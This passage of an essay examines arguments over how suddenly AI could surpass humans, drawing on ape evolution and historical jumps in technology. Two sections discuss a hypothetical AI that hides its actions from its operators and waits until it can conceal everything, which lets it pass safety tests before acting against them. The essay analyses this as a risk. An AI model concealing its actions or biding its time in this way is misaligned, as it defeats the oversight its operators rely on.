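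Drexler's view conflicts most directly with the no-precursor claim, since people use the services throughout development. It conflicts less clearly with the single-target claim. Suppose a mining company asks for a service that can plan a new kind of mine, and the system that develops services produces a competent one within an hour. If that system can do the same for a surgeon and a chemist, it has much of the ability that Bensinger calls general. Drexler's view stays distinct only if developing a service for a new field continues to need a fair amount of field-specific work, or if the ability to develop services itself improves in small steps.

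### A separate miracle

Carl Shulman took Christiano's side on most points in the 2021 discussions. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, in less than a year. But he expected AI to produce a great deal of economic value before that, because systems with worse general intelligence would make up for it with other advantages, such as far more experience than any person could have.

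On this view, ordinary progress is enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Shulman objected that it would be a "separate, additional miracle" for general reasoning to appear suddenly at about the same time as the explosion.

Bensinger found the objection odd because a general reasoner can also do AI research, so he sees one event where Shulman sees two. He added that "general" already means that several world-changing abilities arrive together, so it makes little sense to count each as a new coincidence.

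A reader then asked Bensinger about a different coincidence. If developers are reaching general abilities by scaling up existing systems, it would be strange for someone to invent a new technology of general thought just as they get there. Bensinger replied that he would expect leaps even from scaling alone. He can then defend a sudden jump without a new invention, but that defense doesn't help someone like Byrnes, who thinks language models lack the crucial algorithm.

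Byrnes can reply that a sudden arrival only requires the missing algorithm to turn up before language models automate AI research. Suppose language models would do this in a certain year, and the algorithm is equally likely to turn up in any of the fifty years centred on it. The chance that both happen in the same year is only 2%, but the algorithm comes first in about half the cases. Shulman's objection is much stronger against the combination of a sudden arrival and no important precursors, since that requires the algorithm to turn up before language models become very useful. Each year in which ordinary AI becomes more useful and nobody finds the algorithm makes that combination less likely.

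### What the Wright brothers had before the Flyer

Both sides use the Wright brothers as an example. Yudkowsky pointed out that they built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Christiano thought the reason the Flyer mattered little at first was closely related to the reason so few people had been working on aeroplanes. If a primitive aeroplane had been worth a fortune, a large industry would have been trying to build one, and two brothers with a bicycle shop would have been unlikely to succeed first.

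In the follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano based this argument on his beliefs that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. The more people have already searched an area, the more confident he is that nobody will find a small idea there with a huge effect.

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work. He said Christiano also has to assume that AGI costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion before then, and that $10 billion buys much of the benefit because there are no really large thresholds on the way. He added that a core research team often can't grow usefully beyond about 50 people, so more money doesn't always produce more progress.

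The argument also depends on where the money is spent. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky imagined AGI on a "weird outskirt" of a trillion-dollar industry, where somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Christiano's view rules this out, since he expects the system that matters to be a plain example of a technology that is already earning trillions. But he also thinks large improvements are easier to make where few people have spent money, so he should expect a jump if AGI is on a neglected outskirt. We can't tell whether it is from the size of the whole industry.

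Bensinger objected on different grounds. He agreed that the first AGI will be bad compared with later AGIs, but said Christiano's argument also requires it to be unimpressive compared with the non-AGI systems before it, which doesn't follow from the fact that first versions are usually bad. He argued that a prototype's effect depends on how that particular thing works, not on how important people find it. The first telescope didn't take over the world, but he considered this little evidence about the first artificial scientist, especially since general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans.

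Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended such comparisons. He argued that if new discoveries very rarely have an immediate large impact across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and that reason may well apply to AI too. In his example, one technology in twenty has such an impact, so someone who knows nothing else should give AI about a 5% chance of having one, and revise that estimate after learning how AI works.

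A 5% chance that AGI will have a sudden effect means odds of 1 to 19. To reach even odds, someone would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI will have a sudden effect as it is if AGI won't. Learning that general reasoning works by an entirely different mechanism from existing AI might be evidence that strong. Shah gave the example of ordinary bombs, where nobody would expect anything special to happen when one first became big enough to destroy a football stadium. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a bomb based on new physics.

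Shah saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, so he stayed near 5%. Bensinger thought the comparison with humans already settled which kind of thing AGI is, and he compared Shah's approach to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. They were therefore disagreeing about the single-target claim. The history of telescopes and steam engines is fairly good evidence if general reasoning is more of what existing networks do, but nearly irrelevant if it is a new kind of mechanism.

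### Forerunners that change nothing

Yudkowsky says that however sudden the takeoff, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that seem to lead up to AGI. But he denies that these systems will have changed much. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and carried 10% as many transactions.

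These are good counterexamples to the step from "95% of the technology" to "at least 10% of the effect", but weaker examples of sudden impact. Amazon began by selling books, and early bitcoins were worth almost nothing. In each case the weak version that Christiano expects did exist, but as an earlier stage of the same company or currency rather than a separate predecessor. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think AGI would skip that stage, and he believes self-improvement provides one.

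His other reasons concern the world around the AI. Suppose a system would act against its operators if it could get away with it, but can hide only 95% of what it does. It has good reason to wait, because the operators would probably catch it. A slightly better system that can hide everything could act at once, and the operators would have seen nothing unusual beforehand. The AI's impact would jump even though its capability had grown only a little, so the example supports the fear of having no warning but not the sharp-crossing claim.

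An AI's ability can also grow at a steady rate while its effect on society changes suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians might later draw a smooth curve through both years, but people at the time would not have had that curve.

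Yudkowsky also considered regulation, since new aeroplanes, medicines and houses all need permission. He thought the economy rewarded cleverness only if it was enough to get around the authorities entirely, as Bitcoin did.

Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed this sector by sector. Shulman noted that US manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars a year and that the law already permits robotic factories, which are limited mainly by what robots can do cheaply enough. Software is worth close to half a trillion dollars, and almost nobody regulates how companies write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice and serve many more clients.

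Yudkowsky replied that Shulman had listed reasons for optimism without estimating how much would go wrong. After GPT-2, Yudkowsky had thought that machine translation might soon break down barriers in the labour market, but it hadn't. He also doubted that cheaper warehouses would do much for the economy, since Amazon can't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fall to a tenth. Shulman answered that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would be a huge technology even after allowing for that. I think Shulman has the stronger argument, at least for software, because a regulator would have to do something quite new to stop companies from using AI to write their own code.

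Christiano replied to the self-improvement argument that whatever the decisive system can do, earlier systems could do almost as well. If a system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system that could do it in a month existed years earlier and would have acted first. He expects that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

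If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would be 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 24. The first three doublings would take 21 months, and all the rest would happen in the next three. Real research would hit some limit long before an infinite number of doublings, but even the continuous account ends with abrupt change in calendar time. It differs from Yudkowsky's account mainly in the first year or two, when anyone could see AI speeding up its own development.

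Yudkowsky wasn't sure this first year would be visible, because he didn't know what to measure. When Christiano asked whether one could compare AI systems in 2021 and 2022 to discuss the rate of progress, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

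The exchange clarified where the participants disagreed. Yudkowsky accepts, in some sense, that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that it will matter almost as much. Christiano denies that there is a core of generality that systems must have before they become important, and he called the models built on such a core "bonkers". Bensinger accepts that precursors are possible but doubts that the systems just before AGI will be slightly worse versions of it rather than a different technology. Hanson denies that there will be a single product that could have a worse version.

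### What would surprise each side

The two sides found it hard to turn their disagreement into bets. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying reality had surprised people like him but didn't name a future event that would. Yudkowsky thought both views were consistent with the present world and that their predictions would differ only for later events.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made some progress in discussing the size of individual discoveries. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power. He meant an innovation that took little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether the 2017 transformer design would have met this standard.

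Christiano first guessed that the gain wouldn't exceed four times. He then checked the original translation results and found gains of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He still didn't expect more gains that large, because he thinks they become rarer as a field grows, whereas Yudkowsky did expect more. Christiano's wrong guess about the best-known recent case is a little awkward for him, though he had said that it would take smaller and smaller jumps to surprise him over time.

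Shulman also said he would start to believe Yudkowsky if the graphs of progress in automated programming or competition mathematics bent sharply because of one local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer. Both agree that GPT-3 is some evidence for the gradualists, because researchers had measured how performance improved with scale and roughly predicted how good it would be. Yudkowsky warned that such trends eventually break. Shulman was confident that this one would continue for the next two factors of ten in scale, but not for ten more.

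Christiano also told Yudkowsky that income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would mean less than $320 million a year after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. A much faster rise than Christiano guessed would count against his numbers, but it would give little support to the no-precursor claim, since a programming assistant that earns billions before AGI is the sort of precursor Christiano predicted.

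### Continuity as a working assumption

Shah was later the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which adopts "approximate continuity" as a working assumption. Under this assumption, general AI capability won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. The paper supports the assumption with the rarity of jumps in other technologies, evidence about how AI has improved so far, and conceptual arguments.

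The assumption relates capability to inputs such as research effort, not to calendar time. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability could pass human level just as quickly without violating the assumption.

For DeepMind, continuity is useful in practice because engineers can test safety measures on weaker systems first. But Yudkowsky's example of the system that hides its actions is a problem for this plan even if capability is perfectly continuous. A safety measure can pass every test on a system that is waiting until it is more capable, then fail on a slightly better one that no longer has to wait. The engineers would have to look for signs of concealment in the weaker system, since its behaviour alone wouldn't warn them.

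## Humans and other apes

Humans are the only known example of general real-world reasoning, so both sides have to explain where it came from. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago. For nearly all the time since, they lived by finding food, making simple tools and dealing with one another, and a talent for algebra did not help them have more surviving children. Yet their descendants use much the same brain to do algebra, astrophysics, metallurgy and surgery.

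In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many in that time. Humans became capable in too many fields for each to have needed its own genes, so a small addition to an ape brain must be able to make all those abilities possible together. If evolution produced such an addition without foresight, AI researchers might find one too.

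Humans' ability to prove theorems is weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution could never have selected for proving theorems, so any species that proves them must use abilities that evolved for something else. Humans show that such abilities exist, but not how common they are, because the same would be true of us however rare they were.

### Three times as many neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a gorilla's 33 billion and a chimpanzee's 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human figure, though often repeated, is uncertain and could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee figure is right, humans have about 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

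Apart from its size, the human brain looks much like any other primate brain. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as big, because the neurons are also bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as big. The human brain fits the primate pattern, and in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) she calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

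The total number of neurons can't be what matters, though. An African elephant has 257 billion, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Fewer than 6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, where humans have about 16 billion.

Some brain proportions differ between humans and other apes. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex, compared with 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. This could be a sign of a new design, or it could be what happens to any primate brain as it gets larger, since the share is also higher in chimpanzees than in small primates.

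If the human brain is just an ape brain with more neurons, it is odd that the extra neurons made so much difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, without a dramatic gain in ability. The increase from chimpanzees to humans is no larger, but humans built spaceships. So either there is a threshold somewhere between 28 and 86 billion neurons, or something other than the number of neurons changed.

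Such a threshold would weaken Christiano's position, because AI developers can triple the size of their models very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2, released only a year earlier, which amounts to more than four triplings. Parameters aren't neurons, but if a threefold difference in size can separate a chimpanzee from a human, one new model could cross the whole gap.

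### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans have a better all-purpose reasoner than apes, we might expect them to do better at every kind of task from an early age. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had never been to school. All of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The physical tasks involved tracking a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and working out which tool would reach some food. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture, following someone's gaze and recognising what a person was trying to do.

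The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, the children got about 74% right and both ape species between 33% and 36%. On the physical tasks, the children were better than the chimpanzees at judging causes before they touched anything, for example by working out from a noise where the reward was. The chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities.

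Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have, early in life, a special set of skills for learning from other people, and that most of their other skills later develop from these. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis and expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Tomasello (2007), one of the same researchers, also attributes what sets humans apart to learning through other people and working with them rather than to "more individual brainpower".

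The result is good evidence against a general advantage that improves all thinking from the start. It is much weaker evidence against a general reasoner that takes twenty years to mature or needs a lot of teaching before it is useful. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, much closer to adulthood than the children were, and an adult engineer would be expected to outperform an adult chimpanzee.

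The tests may also be too coarse to detect the differences that matter. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. Ravens also did about as well, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. We probably can't learn much about the origins of engineering from a test on which ravens match chimpanzees. The social gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the apes had to interpret the behaviour of a human experimenter. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees seemed to anticipate where a person with a false belief about an object's location would look for it.

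### The wait between the brain and science

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the evolution of brains with the history of AI research. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian are scaled to the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees become about one year. The blog calls this comparison forced, but it gives a sense of the proportions. The dates below are approximate, and new finds keep moving the older ones back.

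| Event | Years ago | If seven million years were one year |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the ancestors of chimpanzees | 6–7 million | 1 year |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 6 months |
| First handaxes | 1.8 million | 3 months |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 2 weeks |
| Shell beads and engraved ochre | 100,000 | 5 days |
| Farming | 12,000 | 15 hours |
| Writing | 5,000 | 6 hours |
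| Modern experimental science | 400 | 30 minutes |

On this scale, an AI as capable as a chimpanzee would come about a year before one as capable as a human. Since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

But the table also shows a long delay between modern-sized brains and farming. The earliest members of our species already had brains about as big as ours, yet everyone foraged for the first 96% of the time since then. Skulls don't preserve the brain's wiring, which may have kept changing for a while after brains stopped growing. Even so, people's brains must have been capable of farming and science tens of thousands of years before either began, because some populations had been living apart for 50,000 years or more before anyone farmed, and children from all of them can learn algebra.

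Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, just as cultural change overtook genetic change when it was about as fast. He thought it would be strange to expect AI to take over only once it was enormously faster. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast" as evolution. Nobody can give a date, but the stone tools fit Christiano's picture fairly well. Handaxes changed so little in a million years that bodies were probably changing as quickly as tools. By the time of the first farms, tools were changing far faster than bodies.

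### Algorithm, size, language or culture

Bensinger thinks human brains aren't just bigger chimpanzee brains. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that chimpanzees already have perception, some imagination, a store of concepts, memories of events and learned skills, and that humans might have added the ability to reflect on all of these. This would explain why humans became able to work in so many fields at around the same time. Neuron counts provide no direct evidence for this, but they couldn't reveal a new algorithm anyway.

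Bensinger isn't sure that his view of AI depends on this. He notes that even if a human brain is a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, a chimpanzee brain needn't be a scaled-up version of something like GPT-3.

If size was the main change, the energy available from food may explain why other apes didn't grow brains as large. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes. Larger brains could then have been useful all along, but needed more energy than apes could get from their food.

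Language is an attractive explanation for why humans reason more generally than other apes, because it helps with every subject. People who can talk can plan next week's hunt or warn each other about poisonous berries. But speech leaves no fossils, so we don't know when it began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, probably had language but not mathematics. If so, language alone wasn't enough to produce human-level general reasoning, at least not for a very long time.

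The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that accumulated culture set humans apart from other apes. He thinks individual humans without their cultural knowledge aren't much more intelligent than other apes, and that Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as big as ours, may have been cleverer than we are. As groups collected useful techniques, it became more valuable to have a brain that could learn them, and better learners then collected more techniques. It is hard to explain how this loop started, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and there is little to learn from others when they know very little. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found the same problem in mathematical models, where the capacity to build on other people's knowledge does well once it is common but has trouble spreading while it is rare. Henrich suggests that living on the ground in larger groups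 got our ancestors past this point, though he admits that this part is speculative.

A simple model shows how culture could turn a small change in the brain into a large effect after a long delay. Suppose each generation of a group invents one new technique and passes on 90% of what it knows. The group can never have more than ten techniques, because at ten it forgets one for every one it invents. If slightly better learners pass on 99%, the limit rises to 100, but the group needs about 100 generations, or 2,500 years, to get 63% of the way from the old limit to the new one. At 99.9%, the limit is 1,000 techniques, and covering the same share of the gap takes about 25,000 years.

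Culture can't be the whole explanation, because no amount of it would enable ants to reach the moon. General reasoning and accumulated culture also appeared in the same species at about the same time, and that seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Some scientists have contributed far more than neighbours who had access to the same books, which suggests that individual reasoning matters a lot too.

Orang-utans may help explain the coincidence. Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also makes animals better at working things out alone. This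 is only one comparison, and the two species differ in other ways, but it suggests that culture and individual reasoning could have improved each other.

The cultural explanation has two different implications for AI. An AI trained on human writing starts with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so it can't gain all of that again by learning to accumulate knowledge itself. If it is slightly better than people at building up knowledge, it might just become a very productive member of the existing economy. But it wouldn't have to build up knowledge as slowly as humans did, because programs can copy what they have learned without losing any of it and don't need 25 years to raise the next generation.

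### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main objection is that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, which for a chimpanzee has little to do with designing tools or accumulating culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but there was no selection pressure to make those changes sooner. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, while the rest of the system is still weak. So Christiano expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to have a decent fraction of the usefulness of a human-level system.

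*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. We can learn very little from this about companies that have been trying to sell things from the beginning.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. To build a nuclear power station, a species has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and natural selection would never have adapted a species to each of these fields separately. Humans could do it because the brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals also worked for these fields. He granted that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he thought Christiano had inferred "progress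 will be smooth" from "the circumstances were different" without showing what the new path would be.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examines Christiano's objection, which he calls the changing selection pressures argument. He also asked, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One reply says that there obviously were such changes, since humans evolved, and that the real question is whether AI researchers would fail to find the equivalent ones.

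Developers would probably find a change that immediately improves a product. They could more easily miss one that helps only later, as learning from others does in Boyd and Richerson's models. Suppose a modification lets an AI build on what it learned in earlier jobs. If developers test the AI only on separate problems and wipe its memory after each one, the modification will seem useless. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest for abilities that developers measure, and weaker for those that become useful only after long use.

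Bensinger sees the same difference between evolution and engineering as a reason to expect a bigger jump. It is a good reason to expect AI to go well beyond humans eventually, but it doesn't show that the first systems to do science will be good at it, which is the part Christiano disputes.

Christiano also made a statistical point, which is that the strength of this evidence depends on how plausible his explanation is. Suppose that before looking at apes, someone sees a 30% chance that evolution was selecting for other things and that this would have produced a sudden rise of humans even if intelligence works like any other technology. The sudden rise then had at least a 30% chance of happening if intelligence is ordinary, so observing it can multiply the odds that intelligence is special by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who began with the 5% chance of a sudden effect in Shah's example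 would end up at no more than about 15%.

If Christiano's idea began with only a 5% chance, the multiplier could be as high as 20, and the same person could reach 51%. Yudkowsky thinks that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often start out fairly improbable. But Christiano's relies on something fairly ordinary, that a trait can change quickly when nothing has been selecting for it, so 5% seems too low.

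### What a single case can show

The evidence from apes is the best support for the joint-arrival claim. Chemistry became a science long after astronomy, and genetics later still, but humans didn't have to evolve a new brain for either. They only had to learn, and Bensinger's version of the claim allows for that kind of delay. This shows that one mind can have the machinery for all the sciences, but not that every way of building such a mind produces all of it together. A company that pays only for chemistry is in a very different position from natural selection.

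The short time evolution had and the similarity between human and ape brains give the single-target claim some support. That support is much weaker if culture explains most of the difference between human and ape abilities, because the important invention was then partly a way for many people to pool what they knew. Toddlers and chimpanzees also perform about equally well on physical tasks, which makes an inborn, all-purpose improvement less likely.

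Support for the sharp-crossing claim depends largely on whether we look at the brain or at what people did with it. Brain size roughly tripled over a few million years, which is fast compared with the previous 500 million. The most abrupt changes, from farming to industry, came after the brain had stopped growing, so they are evidence of how suddenly an existing ability can start to have large effects. The human case is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that has made the crossing can ask how it happened. The reply to Ngo mentions the possibility that humans needed one extraordinarily lucky mutation. Even then, any species asking the question would have made the crossing, so our having done so would tell us little about how easily engineers could repeat it.

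The no-precursor claim is mostly unaffected. *Homo erectus* made tools and spread across much of Asia and Africa, but it came nowhere near transforming the planet. Yudkowsky can cite it as a slightly less capable human that had far less effect than humans did, and Christiano can answer that nobody was trying to make it useful. There was no market for chimpanzees' abilities as they evolved, so their history doesn't show what people would have paid for a slightly better chimpanzee.

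## Nuclear weapons and the record of sudden jumps in technology

The history of technology may be a better guide than the history of apes to how suddenly AI could improve, because inventors, unlike natural selection, usually work on things people want. AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for sudden improvements, and nuclear weapons are among the largest it found.

### Counting a jump in years

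AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. The researchers collect past records, such as the heights of the tallest buildings, and fit a trend to them. They work out how long that trend would have taken to reach the new record, then subtract the years that actually passed. They count a jump of over ten years as a discontinuity and one of over 100 years as a large discontinuity.

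Suppose the strongest crane could lift 10 tonnes in 1900 and 20 tonnes in 1950, and a new crane lifts 80 tonnes in 1960. On a linear trend, cranes gained 10 tonnes every 50 years, so the extra 60 tonnes equals 300 years of progress. Those gains took 10 years, so the discontinuity is 290 years. On an exponential trend, cranes doubled in strength every 50 years. Going from 20 to 80 tonnes takes two doublings, or 100 years, so the discontinuity is only 90 years and no longer counts as large.

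The researchers choose between a linear and an exponential trend by eye and don't usually look for a better curve. The choice of curve matters a lot for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards a particular date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

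### Ten clear jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Most of these appeared in data so patchy or noisy that a surprising point means little. Only ten events caused a large discontinuity that the researchers judged a clear break from an established trend.

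| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
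| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

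Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions of things that might have improved suddenly, and mostly studied the ones that looked promising and had usable records. If they had added 200 ordinary trends and found no such jumps in them, the share would have fallen to 5%. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound, though it may have missed jumps in trends it studied only for short periods.

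The 32% is also the chance that a trend jumps at some point in its recorded history, whereas the sharp-crossing claim needs a jump just as AI passes human level. A more relevant figure comes from *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which found that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend on average. If human level is just another point on the trend, the chance that such a jump carries AI past it is roughly one in seven, and probably lower because of how the researchers chose the trends. DeepMind's assumption of continuity relies partly on such jumps being rare, but one in seven isn't negligible, and Grace writes that jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought.

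Several of the jumps had little practical importance. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in product features, such as size or height, had 4.6 discontinuities on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. If this pattern holds for AI, we should expect more jumps in scores on particular tests than in AI's overall usefulness.

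A record can also jump because of gradual progress elsewhere. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for Atlantic crossing speed therefore jumped in one day because of sixteen years of ordinary progress in aeroplane speed, and anyone following both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

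A machine chemist might arrive in the same way. It could get steadily better at reading papers, planning experiments and repairing equipment, yet do no research without human help until the weakest of these skills was good enough. The amount of unaided research would then rise sharply, even though the separate skills had improved slowly.

Progress also tends to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a pause in which people could adjust.

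### A threshold and a gap

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal before they can split a nucleus. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. At the critical mass, each fission causes one more fission on average. The reaction dies out in a smaller mass and grows in a larger one until the metal blows itself apart. If each fission causes two more, 80 generations split about a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

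Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Grace puts the first nuclear weapons at about 4,500 times the power of TNT. On an exponential trend, power had been doubling every 500 years, so the bomb's 11 or so further doublings equaled some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. On a linear trend, the same rounded figures give three million years. The bomb was a jump on either trend, but the size of the jump depends enormously on which trend is used.

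AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction. A kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, while a kilogram of uranium can in principle release about 80 million megajoules. Per kilogram, the first bombs released only about one four-thousandth of what uranium can. They were very poor nuclear devices, as Christiano would expect of a first version, but they still released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT. Bensinger allows that the first AGI could also be a poor example of its kind and still be far better than what came before it.

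Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives the critical mass a different role. New technologies often start out barely better than old ones. The first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary record-breaking cars, for example, were only slightly faster, and then they kept improving. She thinks a fission bomb couldn't start like that, because there is no nuclear explosion without a chain reaction. A reader objected that a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would fizzle, and that the United States later built a warhead, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. The objection shows that weak nuclear explosions are possible, and that the Americans of 1945 had little reason to use scarce material on one. But there is still a jump, because even that warhead was a few hundred times as powerful as TNT per kilogram.

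### Before and after the first bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, in December 1942. It crossed the critical threshold two and a half years before the first bomb test in July 1945, and produced about half a watt. The team also approached the threshold gradually. As they withdrew a control rod step by step, the neutron count levelled off higher each time, and Fermi could predict when it would stop levelling off.

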